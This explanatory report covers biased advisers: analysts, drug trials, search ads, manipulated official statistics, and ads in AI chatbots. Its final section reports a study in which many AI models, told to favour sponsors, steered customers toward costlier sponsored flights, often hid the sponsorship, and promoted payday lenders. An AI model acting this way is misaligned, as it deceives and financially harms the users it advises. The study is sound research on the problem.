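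Banks gave worse advice about their own underwriting clients than about other companies, even though an underwriter studies a company closely before selling its shares and might be expected to advise better on it. Michaely and Womack compared each bank's recommendations of its clients with its recommendations of other companies. Twelve of the 14 banks did better on the other companies, so the result doesn't come from a few incompetent banks. If there were no real difference, 12 or more of the 14 would do better on non-clients by chance less than 1% of the time.

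This doesn't prove that the analysts were lying, though an investor who follows their advice loses the same amount whether or not they were. Michaely and Womack point out that companies may choose the bank that values them most highly, and that an analyst who has helped sell a company may become attached to it and overlook bad news.

Investors seemed to discount the conflicted advice a little, since prices rose less when the underwriter's analyst made the recommendation, though the difference was only marginally significant. The later gap suggests that they didn't discount it enough. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter*, used a broader measure of conflict, which included pressure to win future clients as well as to please current ones. They also found that analysts with larger conflicts were more positive, but concluded that the market as a whole allowed for this. In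 2007, Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar had found that large investors discounted the recommendations, while small investors tended to take them literally. In models of reputation, this mixture of sophisticated and trusting clients makes bias profitable.

*Conflict or Credibility* defends the practice, arguing that favourable research let banks pass on good news that would have been legally risky to include in a company's official sale documents. It also argues that promising such research committed the bank to seeking a higher price for the shares. Both effects could help companies raise money, but neither would help an investor who bought on the recommendation and did worse than the market for a year.

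The academic evidence appeared in 1999. In 2002 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, published emails in which Merrill Lynch analysts privately ridiculed shares they were recommending to the public. In 2003 ten large firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion in total. They also had to separate research from investment banking, stop basing analysts' pay on banking revenue, and supply clients with independent research for five years.

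Ohad Kadan and colleagues (2009) found that after these reforms, an analyst's chance of issuing an optimistic recommendation no longer depended on whether the company was a client. Analysts were still reluctant to issue pessimistic recommendations about clients. Recommendations overall became less informative, because neutral and negative ones became more common and were a weaker guide to a share's prospects. Shane Corwin and colleagues (2017) compared banks that had signed the settlement with banks that hadn't, and found that bias towards clients fell substantially only at those that had signed. Embarrassment alone should have reduced bias in both groups, so the new rules probably caused most of the drop. Investors still read analysts' reports.

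### Drug trials paid for by drug companies

Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products, and doctors use the results to decide what to prescribe. A systematic review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017), for the research network Cochrane, combined studies comparing industry-funded research on drugs and medical devices with research funded in other ways. Industry-funded research was 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on whether the treatment worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. At the second ratio, if 50 of every 100 studies funded in other ways reached a favourable conclusion, 67 of every 100 industry-funded studies would.

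Companies may select the most promising drugs for trials, which would explain part of the difference. Poor laboratory practice or careless randomisation probably doesn't explain it, because Lundh and colleagues found that industry-funded trials did about as well as others on most standard checks of quality, and were better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who was receiving the drug. But the conclusions of industry-funded trials matched their results less often than those of other trials did.

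A company can also decide which trials doctors read about. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) traced 74 antidepressant trials that companies had registered with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator. The FDA considered 38 of them positive, and journals published all but one of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, and 11 were published in a form that suggested a positive result. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA considered only 51% of all 74 positive.

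This bias became known gradually, through lawsuits, regulators' files and reviews like these. In 2005 leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling patients, which makes it easier to notice when a trial's results are missing. Journals also ask authors to disclose who funded their research.

Doctors do respond to disclosure of who funded a drug trial. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent American physicians summaries of invented trials of invented drugs, and 269 replied. The trials varied in rigor, and each summary named a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (a public funder) or no funder. The odds that a physician would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high with industry funding as with public funding. Industry funding made physicians less willing to prescribe even when the trial was rigorous,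 so a company that ran an excellent trial lost credibility because of what other companies had done. A doctor who distrusts all industry-funded work may also keep a patient off a drug that works.

Even so, doctors kept relying on industry-funded trials when they prescribed drugs. Regulators won't approve a drug without trials, and no public body funds enough of them to replace the ones companies pay for.

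### Search engines

In 1998, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, then students at Stanford University, published a paper on their prototype search engine, Google. They predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". Google's top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers, and they thought an engine that sold phone advertisements would struggle to justify that result to its advertisers. They also warned that such bias would be hard to detect, because even experts find search engines difficult to evaluate.

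Google began selling text advertisements beside its results in 2000. Some rivals sold places within the results, and a consumer group, Commercial Alert, complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In 2002 the FTC's staff sent search companies a letter saying they should clearly distinguish paid results from unpaid ones, but took no formal action. The staff wrote again in 2013 because the labels and shading that marked paid results had become less noticeable.

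Exposure had little visible effect on people's use of search engines or their trust in them. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of American internet users who used search engines rose from 84% in 2004 to 91% in 2012. The share of search users who considered the engines fair and unbiased was 68% in a report from early 2005 and 66% in 2012.

The evidence suggests that most search users didn't understand the labels on paid results. In Pew's 2005 report, 62% of search users were unaware of any distinction between paid and unpaid results. When Dirk Lewandowski and colleagues (2018) showed screenshots of Google results to a representative sample of 1,000 German internet users, only a small percentage could reliably tell the advertisements from the rest. The labels may have helped the minority who understood them, but they can't explain why most of the others trusted the results.

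It is more plausible that trust survived because many users didn't notice the advertising. Nearly half of the users in Pew's 2005 report said they would stop using search engines that weren't clear about paid results, so there was trust to lose. But people often don't do what they say they would in surveys, and an experiment by Navdeep Sahni and Charles Zhang suggests that the advertisements themselves didn't drive people away. When a search engine made advertisements less prominent for some of 3.3 million American users, those users searched slightly less than the others. Someone searching for a local plumber, for example, may want to see an advertisement. The experiment didn't test how people react when they learn that a result they thought was neutral was paid for.

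Keeping advertisements apart from the results also limited the damage. A user who clicks on a paid link for running shoes can return to the page and find the unpaid ranking still there, so they can easily check the advice and correct a poor choice. This separation didn't prevent every kind of bias. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for giving its own shopping comparison service a prominent place in search results while demoting rivals. Google's share of searches remained close to 90%.

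That result suggests that users lacked a convenient alternative. In 2024 a US court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying to be the default on phones and browsers. The judge cited a 2020 internal Google study, which indicated that the company could make its search results significantly worse without losing search revenue. Users' ignorance of the advertising helped preserve trust, and the separate ranking meant fewer bad surprises, but default settings would have kept people using Google even if they had trusted it less.

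### Why some advisers collapse

Exposure can destroy an adviser paid by those it judges, as happened to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. Companies pay their own auditors, and Andersen earned large fees from Enron, an energy company, for both auditing and consulting. Enron collapsed in late 2001 after revealing that it had misstated its profits and debts. In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice, in a case about the destruction of Enron documents. Clients left, and the firm stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

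The law still required every public company to have an auditor, but companies could replace Andersen with one of four other large firms, and an audit signed by Andersen now alarmed the investors it was supposed to reassure. The two largest credit rating agencies were harder to replace because they had failed together and many contracts named them or relied on their rating scales. Doctors had no comparable supply of independently funded trials. Search users could have switched in seconds, but most saw no loss they could blame on the search engine, and they stayed with the default.

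An adviser is most likely to collapse, then, when its users can see the harm, trace it to that adviser, and move to another that the scandal hasn't touched. If one of these conditions is missing, people tend to keep using the advice, whether or not they trust it. No law or contract obliges the public to consult a particular chatbot, so a chatbot's owner doesn't have the protection that rating agencies had. The owner may still be protected as the search engine was, if users can't recognise a biased answer or if the chatbot comes preinstalled on their phones.

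## What happened to public bodies pressed to give convenient answers?

National statistical offices and public health agencies don't charge the people they report on, and much of their authority depends on the belief that they are politically independent. But governments appoint these bodies' leaders, set their budgets, and benefit when inflation looks low or hiring looks strong.

### Argentina's inflation figures

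Consumer prices in Argentina rose by 12.3% in 2005. The next year the government imposed price controls and pressed the staff of the national statistics institute, INDEC, to change how they measured inflation. Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia (2016) describe some of the requests in *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics*. Officials asked which shops INDEC collected prices from. They also wanted the index to switch automatically away from products whose prices were rising fastest, and to use a product's controlled price even when shops had none in stock. Each of these technical-sounding requests could have lowered the inflation figure.

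In February 2007 the government fired Graciela Bevacqua, the statistician who ran the consumer price index, and gave her post to an aide of the secretary of interior commerce. Reported monthly inflation fell from 1.1% in January to 0.4% in February. Over a full year, those rates would compound to about 14% and 5%. INDEC also stopped publishing several detailed price series and announced changes in method that it never explained.

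A lower index reduced what the government owed on its inflation-linked debt. The saving was smaller than it looked, because the government's own pension funds held most of that debt. Investors soon understood what had happened and demanded higher interest on new loans. In 2008 the government paid 15% on debt it sold to Venezuela.

INDEC's employees exposed the manipulation almost at once, and others then measured its size. In March 2008 a website began publishing a daily index based on prices in online shops. It showed inflation at three times the official rate. Cavallo co-founded the academic project behind that index, but others got similar results from different data. Bevacqua's think tank collected prices with INDEC's old method, and several provinces still published their own figures. Annual inflation averaged about ten percentage points higher in the unofficial indices than in the official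 one.

Argentina's government fined private consultants 500,000 pesos in 2011 for refusing to share the methods behind their inflation estimates, and later threatened to prosecute those who kept publishing. Opposition members of Congress, who were immune from prosecution, published an average of the private estimates. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) censured Argentina in February 2013. INDEC, the national statistics agency, introduced a new index in January 2014, but within a few months its inflation figures had also drifted below the unofficial ones.

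The manipulation was therefore exposed early, but the exposure changed little. A statistical office has no customers to lose, and the government that benefited from the false figures also controlled the people who produced them. The manipulation ended only after voters elected an opposition president in 2015. INDEC's new director compared the institute to "scorched earth", suspended the index and brought Bevacqua back, though the new government fired her again within months. INDEC began publishing a rebuilt index in June 2016, and the IMF lifted its censure that November.

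### How Argentines read a figure they distrusted

While the manipulation lasted, households' expectations of inflation moved away from the official figures towards the unofficial ones. People either ignored INDEC or adjusted its numbers for the bias. In December 2012 Cavallo and colleagues tested this in an online survey of 3,138 adults. Most respondents read one sentence stating that annual inflation was about 10%, 20% or 30%, according to either an official or an unofficial source. A control group read nothing. Everyone then estimated inflation over the past year.

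The researchers could do this without lying, because real indicators matched all six messages. INDEC's consumer price index showed inflation of about 10%, but its broader measure of prices across the economy showed about 20%. The government couldn't lower that figure to 10% too, because official economic growth would then have been an implausible 15% or more. The official figure for wage growth, which economists used as a rough guide to inflation, was near 30%.

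| Inflation rate in the message | Average estimate after an official source | Average estimate after an unofficial source |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.5% | 26.4% |
| 20% | 33.6% | 28.9% |
| 30% | 42.1% | 34.8% |

The control group's average was 28.3%. An official 10% had almost the same effect as an unofficial 20%, and an official 20% almost the same effect as an unofficial 30%, so respondents were adding back roughly the ten points that INDEC had removed. If they had ignored official figures, the estimates in the middle column would all be about the same. If they had taken official figures at face value, the two columns would match.

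Cavallo and colleagues explain this with a model in which a person corrects each source for the bias they expect, then averages it with other evidence and with what they already believed:

new belief = (1 − w₁ − w₂) × old belief + w₁ × unofficial figure + w₂ × (official figure − expected bias)

The weights w₁ and w₂ are larger for sources that the person considers more precise. Someone who expects an official figure to be 10 points too low reads a reported 10% as 20%. A biased adviser can therefore still inform someone who knows roughly how biased it is, as in Crawford and Sobel's model.

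The respondents were better educated than most Argentines (61% had a degree, against 16% of the population) and much less likely to have voted for the president. Reweighting the sample to match the country gave similar results. But people may also shift their estimates towards any number they have just read, and in earlier work the same researchers found that only about half of the reaction to such messages was genuine learning. Argentines also had almost six years of practice, with inflation on the front pages and several rival indices to compare, whereas someone who suspects a chatbot of favouring one mattress has no such index to show how large the bias is.

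The manipulation may also have made good news harder to believe. Raising the unofficial figure from 20% to 30% moved people's inflation estimates by 5.9 points, but raising it from 10% to 20% moved them by only 2.5. Cavallo and colleagues suggest that people had come to suspect any low figure, even from an independent source, though they have no data from before 2007 to test this. Between December 2012 and July 2013, unofficial inflation fell by five points while households' expectations rose by one point.

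### The World Bank's *Doing Business* ranking

The World Bank, which lends to governments, used to publish an annual report, *Doing Business*, that ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. The 2018 edition came out in October 2017, and a draft of it put China 85th. At the time, the Bank was asking its member countries for more capital. According to WilmerHale, a law firm that later investigated for the Bank's board, China and other countries worried about how the increase would affect their ownership shares.

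Staff tried adding Hong Kong's data to China's, but that didn't help enough. Niepelt's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings* quotes the allegation that Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive at the time, then "became directly involved". Staff changed China's data on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes, and China moved up to 78th. The Portland Press Herald reported that investigators concluded Georgieva and the office of the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, had both put pressure on staff. The investigators also described Georgieva thanking a senior research director for doing his "bit for multilateralism". He took this to mean he had helped avoid angering China during the negotiations. Staff can learn what their leaders want from remarks like that, without receiving an order.

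Georgieva, who was head of the IMF by the time the findings came out, said she disagreed "fundamentally" with them. The IMF's board reviewed the case in October 2021, decided that the evidence did not conclusively show she had acted improperly, and kept her in the job. The dispute is over who caused the changes. WilmerHale did not check the data, because the Bank's own reviews had already found irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions. Those in the 2020 edition concerned Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan, according to NorvanReports' *World Bank Group to discontinue ‘Doing Business’ report*.

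Argentines could compare the official inflation rate with their shopping bills, but nobody could tell from experience whether a country should rank 78th or 85th in *Doing Business*. In *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*, Romer, the Bank's former chief economist, who was responsible for the 2017 edition, recalls his earlier concern about how easily people could manipulate the rankings. Even so, the Bank began its review only after a report from inside the Bank in June 2020, more than two years after China's altered ranking appeared. Its board released WilmerHale's findings on 16 September 2021, and the Bank closed *Doing Business* the same day.

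The World Bank could close its *Doing Business* ranking because no country depended on it the way countries depend on an inflation index. Its replacement, *Business Ready*, first appeared in 2024 and does not combine a country's scores into an overall rank, so governments have less to lobby for.

### The US jobs figures

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes US employment and inflation figures, reported weak hiring in July and sharply reduced its estimates for May and June. President Donald Trump fired BLS commissioner Erika McEntarfer the same day. *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) quotes his claim that the numbers were "RIGGED in order to make the Republicans, and ME, look bad".

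The BLS routinely revises its job figures, because the first estimate for a month relies on the employers who have replied by then and more replies arrive later. According to The Washington Times (2025), Trump complained mainly about an older error, in which the BLS overestimated job growth under President Biden by 818,000. But the BLS announced that correction in August 2024, less than three months before the election, which is hard to reconcile with an aim of helping the Democrats win. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) also explains that the commissioner plays no part in producing the estimates and sees them only shortly before release. William Beach, who ran the BLS in Trump's first term, called the accusation "totally groundless".

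The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the administration defended itself by pointing to the size of the revisions and saying that the numbers needed to be "fair and accurate". The BLS did have faults. *BLS took steps to fix data release failures* (Revell, 2026) describes an inspector general's finding that the agency had released inflation and employment data at the wrong times in 2024. Such lapses can give some traders an unfair advantage, but they are not evidence that anyone altered the figures.

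Trump first chose E.J. Antoni, a conservative critic of the BLS, to replace McEntarfer, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. On 7 August 2026 the Senate voted 51 to 47 to confirm Brett Matsumoto, an economist who had worked at the BLS since 2015. *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026) reports no evidence of manipulation. Hours before the vote, the BLS had published its largest downward revisions since those before McEntarfer's dismissal. The agency still publishes figures that a president would not want. *The Employment Situation* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026), released on 4 December, estimated that the country had lost 6,000 jobs in November.

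Shortages of staff and money may threaten the figures more than direct orders do. More than a third of senior posts at the BLS were vacant at the start of 2026, after a year of layoffs and resignations. The agency had collected fewer consumer prices and dropped about 350 producer price indexes to save money, and the administration had disbanded the agency's outside advisory boards. The American Statistical Association's *New Report Documents Challenges Facing Federal Statistical System* (2025) reports that most federal statistical agencies lost 20–30% of their staff.

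Not all of this is political punishment. Mutikani notes that both parties underfunded the BLS for years, and eight of the 13 main statistical agencies have lost at least 16% of their purchasing power since 2009. Whatever the motive, smaller samples make estimates less precise, and larger errors make it easier for the next politician to call the numbers rigged.

The administration also plans to remove job protections from about 50,000 federal employees who work on policy. Erica Groshen, a former BLS commissioner, fears that the plan will include statisticians, who don't make policy but whose figures affect it. Officials who could replace statisticians at will would have less need to tell them what to report.

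### What an accusation does to sound figures

The day before McEntarfer's dismissal, a group of statistics experts said in an interim report that they had confidence in federal data and had found no sign of meddling. They then amended the report to warn that accusing agency heads of manipulation would itself undermine trust.

Surveys by the polling firm SSRS, SSRS (2025) and SSRS (2026), asked the same questions before and after the firing:

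| Group | Tend to trust federal statistics, June 2025 | March 2026 | Agree that statistical agencies are honest and professional, June 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 53% | 47% | 38% | 35% |
| Republicans | 56% | 53% | 34% | 34% |
| Democrats | 57% | 50% | 53% | 41% |
| Independents | 47% | 39% | 31% | 30% |

Trump had accused the BLS of favouring Democrats, yet Democrats' opinion of the agencies fell much further than Republicans'. Most Democrats rejected the accusation, and in a YouGov poll 64% of them called the firing unjustified and 3% justified. They may have worried about what Trump's appointees would do next. A president who makes a false accusation and then replaces the accused can therefore make both sides distrust the figures, because those who believe him doubt the old ones and the rest doubt the new ones.

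The overall fall was modest, and the firing may not explain all of it, since layoffs and a long government shutdown happened in the same period. In a separate series in the American Statistical Association's *Assessing and Monitoring the Health of Federal Statistics*, trust was 55% in June 2025 and 51% in September 2026, a difference that could be due to chance.

But the correction that helped Argentines misleads people when their distrust is unfounded. If the BLS correctly reports 3% inflation and a shopper believes that officials have taken off two points, the shopper will conclude that inflation is 5%. In an earlier US survey by Cavallo and colleagues, 32% of respondents distrusted official inflation statistics, and their inflation expectations were, on average, 50% higher than those of other respondents. Their distrust may have raised their expectations, or feeling prices rise fast may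 have led them to distrust the statistics.

Bloom and colleagues estimated the economic damage from the firing by measuring how much economic policy uncertainty rose afterward and using earlier research on what such a rise costs the economy. They calculated that preserving trust in official statistics brings about $25 of benefit for every $1 of the agency's budget. They call this a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and the true figure could be much lower because Trump fired McEntarfer on the day of a poor jobs report and a day after ordering new tariffs, both of which could have made businesses more uncertain.

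### The CDC and trust that follows the party in power

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advises Americans on vaccines and infectious disease. Unlike the BLS, it changed its advice after political appointees took over. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that recommends vaccines. He said they had too many conflicts of interest and that replacing them would restore public trust. In August the White House fired the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, who later testified that Kennedy had pressed her to approve vaccine recommendations in advance. Kennedy denied it. In January 2026 the administration reduced the number of vaccines recommended for all children, arguing that this brought US recommendations closer to those of other rich countries. Within weeks, KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found trust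 in the CDC at its lowest since the COVID-19 pandemic.

Trust in the CDC did not recover. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *One Year In* (2026) reports a spring 2026 poll of 2,205 adults in which 50% trusted the agency's health recommendations, down from 77% a year earlier. In the same poll, 68% agreed that leaders' personal beliefs had too much influence on federal health recommendations. *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low* (Adkins, 2026) reports a September 2026 Gallup poll in which 26% rated the agency excellent or good, compared with 66% in 2003.

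This fall was much larger than the one for federal statistics. The questions differ, but it makes sense that people would react more strongly to new advice about their children than to the firing of an official whose agency kept publishing much as before.

Trust in the CDC rose only among Republicans, from 63% to 67%, according to PBS News' *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC’s public health recommendations* (2026). The partisan shift is clearer for federal agencies in general. AP-NORC (2026) found that the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in their information rose from 26% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%.

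Some distrust of official unemployment figures predates the recent firings. Before taking office in 2017, Trump had dismissed the unemployment rate as fake. That March, his press secretary said that Trump now considered it "very real", HuffPost reported. Voters' views also changed with the party in power. In a YouGov poll in August 2025, 54% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans believed that the government undercounted the unemployed, whereas under Biden, Republicans had been the more suspicious party. The Bureau of Labor Statistics could not have satisfied both sides by being more accurate, because their opinions depended partly on who was president.

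But voters don't judge every agency by party alone. In YouGov's February survey, *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026), 35% of Republicans and 27% of Democrats called the BLS trustworthy. For the CDC, the figures were 33% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, even though a Republican administration had been running it for a year. Many Republicans had distrusted the CDC since the pandemic, and many Democrats may still have been thinking of its career scientists.

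Many people who lost trust in the CDC could still turn to state or local health agencies. In the Harvard poll, 70% trusted health recommendations from their local public health agency and 66% trusted those from their state's. Both figures had fallen over the year, but by less than the CDC's. The national unemployment rate has no local equivalent, so people who distrust the BLS have fewer alternatives.

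## Do sponsors change what AI systems recommend?

Chatbot owners have begun to take money from companies whose products their chatbots discuss, as search engines did about 25 years ago. No public evidence shows that these payments have changed ChatGPT's answers. But there is good evidence that most AI models will favour a sponsor if the business that deploys them asks them to.

### Advertisements in ChatGPT

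Major AI companies once described advertising in chat as "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort", according to *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would put ads below ChatGPT's answers (Fortune, 2026). It began testing them on 9 February with American adults on the free plan or the $8-a-month Go plan. More expensive plans had no ads, though *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports that OpenAI did not rule out adding them.

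OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) promises that answers will remain "independent and unbiased". The company says it labels every ad as sponsored and keeps it visually separate from the answer. Advertisers learn only totals, such as how many people clicked, and don't see conversations. Free users can turn the ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

OpenAI announced ad trials in Canada, Australia and New Zealand in March, and in the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea in May. OpenAI said the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but its announcement gave no figures.

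OpenAI's limits on advertising have been less stable than its promise about answers. In February it barred ads from appearing near topics such as health and politics, and said it would expand as its safeguards improved. By August it allowed some health and finance ads and had changed its rules four times since March (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*).

How often ChatGPT users see an ad depends on what they ask about. Search Engine Land reported ads on roughly one in five questions on the free plan, most often for questions about travel. In data on American desktop users, ads appeared in 47% of conversations about video games (Southern, *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows*, September 2026). Users who mentioned a brand, such as Netflix, sometimes saw an ad for a direct competitor.

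### How OpenAI chooses an ad

OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation, and can also use the user's past chats and the ads they have clicked on or dismissed. In October, OpenAI said that a custom language model works out what the user wants over several messages, runs an auction among advertisers, and places the winning ad (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*).

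*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes this as a relevance-weighted second-price auction. In the usual version, the platform multiplies each bid by the ad's relevance to get a score, and the highest score wins. The winner pays the smallest amount that would still have won. Suppose one mattress maker bids £2 per click with a relevance of 0.5, and another bids £1.50 with a relevance of 0.8. Their scores are 1.0 and 1.2, so the lower bidder wins. It pays £1.25 per click, because 1.25 × 0.8 matches the other bidder's score of 1.0. OpenAI's exact formula may differ.

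So a language model reads the conversation to sell advertising beside it. This doesn't bias the answer if nothing about the advertisers influences the model that writes it. OpenAI's promise implies that nothing does, but outsiders can't inspect the system to check.

### Who sees the ads

In October 2026 the Brookings Institution, a think tank, published *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), which analyses who sees ads on ChatGPT's cheaper plans. The three researchers had released a large audit with Ro Encarnación in August. They created 91 simulated accounts to represent people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial groups, then asked ChatGPT questions from a set of 335 prompts (Communicate Online, *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*).

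*CHO-Bench* (2026), which reused the data, reports 3,602 ads across the accounts' 127,801 conversations. Ads therefore appeared in fewer than 3% of conversations, far below Search Engine Land's figure of one in five. The two counts used different questions, and probably different periods, so neither gives a general rate.

Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to see ads. The odds of seeing an ad fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 of median household income. If that rate holds across the income range, an account from a neighbourhood where the median was $20,000 higher had odds about a third lower. The cause can't be determined from the audit, and the pattern is not evidence that OpenAI deliberately targets poorer people. There was no significant relationship between ads and race, but the sample was too small to rule one out.

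### Whether payment affects ChatGPT's answers

The audit also found that the ads were clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers. In November, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Ads for Agents* that they knew of no other audit of ads in a publicly used chatbot. So the best available evidence is consistent with OpenAI's promise.

An answer can be biased even if the ads are separate from it, as Google's ordinary results were when they favoured its own shopping service. Researchers could test for this bias in ChatGPT by switching an advertiser's campaign on and off at random and comparing how often the answers named that advertiser, but they would need help from OpenAI or advertisers. An outsider could more easily compare answers on the free plan with answers on a plan without ads. That comparison would miss any bias in a model that both plans used.

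### What other companies do

Google put ads in AI Overviews, its AI-written search summaries, on desktop computers in May 2025, and had extended them to eleven more countries by December. Google also shows ads in AI Mode, its conversational search. Ads in its AI answers are concentrated in clothing and electronics (Southern, 2026, *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics*). Google said in January 2026 that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app. Microsoft shows ads in its Copilot assistant, separately from the answers.

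Anthropic has declined advertising. It says Claude will not show sponsored links beside conversations, advertisers will not influence Claude's responses, and Claude will not promote products the user didn't ask about. Like OpenAI's promise, this is a company's statement about itself.

A developer's promise about its own chatbot also doesn't cover every product built on its models. A travel site can pay to use a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, write its own system prompt, and earn commission from airlines. The best-known experiment on sponsored recommendations simulates this arrangement.

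### Models asked to favour an airline

Wu and colleagues had 23 models play the assistant on a flight-booking site. In the system prompt, they wrote that the site had arrangements with a few airlines and suggested, but did not require, giving those airlines' flights priority. A customer then asked for help choosing a flight. The model could recommend a sponsored flight for $1,200–1,500 or an unsponsored one on a comparable schedule for $500–700.

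The researchers chose the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial, so a model's bias toward a particular airline can't explain the results. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, customer type and reasoning setting, which determined whether the model worked through the problem before answering.

Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Two rewordings of the instruction made no significant difference. When Wu and colleagues told the models in a follow-up to act only in the customer's interest, most recommended the sponsored flight less often, but many still recommended it some of the time. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often still recommended it in more than 90% of trials, so an operator can't assume that telling a model to put customers first will work.

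Larger models were not reliably fairer. In the Claude and Gemini families, larger models treated customers much better than smaller ones did, and larger GPT models treated them slightly better. In the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families, larger models treated customers worse.

### Rich and poor customers

Wu and colleagues included details in the customers' messages, such as occupation, that suggested how wealthy each customer was. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of the wealthier customers and 49% of the poorer ones. Reasoning widened the gap, mainly because it raised the rate for wealthier customers by about 17 points.

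The gap was especially large for Gemini 3 Pro, though the paper's figures for it conflict. Its rate for wealthier customers was 74%. Its rate for poorer customers is 27% in the introduction but 0% in the results section. Only 0% is consistent with the model's overall average of 37%. Claude 4.5 Opus treated the two groups almost equally.

In another version, Wu and colleagues stated the customer's total funds, from $400 to $200,000, and the site's commission, from 1% to 20% of the fare. They then fitted an equation to each model's choices:

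log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cₙ − cₛ)/w + γ × r × cₛ

Here cₛ is the price of the sponsored flight, cₙ is the price of the other one, w is the customer's wealth, and r is the commission rate. α measures how strongly the model favours the sponsor before the customer's cost and the site's commission are taken into account. A larger β means that the cost to the customer has more effect on the recommendation, and a larger γ means that the site's commission has more effect. The formula divides by wealth because an extra $750 is three-quarters of everything a customer with $1,000 has, but less than 0.4% for one with $200,000.

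Most models tended to recommend the sponsor's flight from the start, but did so less when its cost would hurt the customer more. They responded less consistently to the size of the commission. A higher commission may have had little effect on some models because they already recommended the sponsored flight almost every time.

Some models recommended flights that customers couldn't afford. When the customer could afford only the cheaper flight, the models recommended the sponsored one 21% of the time on average. That rose to 31.5% when the customer could afford neither. With reasoning on, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight to 93% of the poorer customers who could afford neither.

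### Undisclosed sponsorship and harmful loans

In a second experiment, the customer had already chosen an airline that wasn't a sponsor and asked the model to book it. Every model sometimes mentioned a sponsored alternative. Another AI model, GPT-4o, graded how the replies described the flights and what they left out. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about prices, durations or stops.

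More seriously, models that mentioned the sponsored flight failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. They hid the price less often, in 21% of cases, and it was mostly older or weaker models that did so. Some models also praised the sponsored flight more than the one the customer had asked for. Grok 4.1 Fast did this about 96% of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did. Because sponsors were assigned at random, the sponsored flight should have been the better one in at most half of cases.

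In the last experiment, models had instructions to promote payday lenders, which make very expensive short-term loans, when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". A customer in financial trouble then asked for advice.

| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Mentioned a sponsored flight to a customer who had chosen another | Didn't disclose the sponsorship when mentioning it | Promoted a payday lender |
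|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 37% | at least 60% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 71% | 69% | at least 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 88% | 89% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 80% | 70% | at least 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 74% | 98% | 0–1% |

The figures for mentioning and disclosing sponsored flights are averages across customer types and reasoning settings. Some numbers in the paper conflict because not all of them are averages. For GPT-5.1, the abstract gives 94%, its highest rate in any one setting, while the introduction gives 88%, its average. The figure for how often Claude 4.5 Opus mentioned a sponsored flight is less certain, because the detailed results range from 56% to 90% but the text gives 28% and 50%.

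No model was best on every measure. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the sponsored flight least often and almost never promoted the loans, but it was the worst of these five at disclosing sponsorship. Grok 4.1 Fast favoured sponsors most but was also the best at disclosing sponsorship.

Wu and colleagues also had the models act as study assistants and told them to promote paid homework services when the student needed them. Every model tried to solve the student's maths problem itself, so none held back help to make a sale. But Grok 4.1 Fast advertised a service in 47% of replies and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25%, while the GPT-5 models never did.

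### Repeating the experiment

*Just Ask for a Table* reports an attempt to repeat these experiments on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models from the original study. On average, the ten recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time and the OpenAI models 53%. Individual models ranged from 17% to 81%, with the highest rate from Qwen3.5-9B, which was released in February 2026, too late for the original study.

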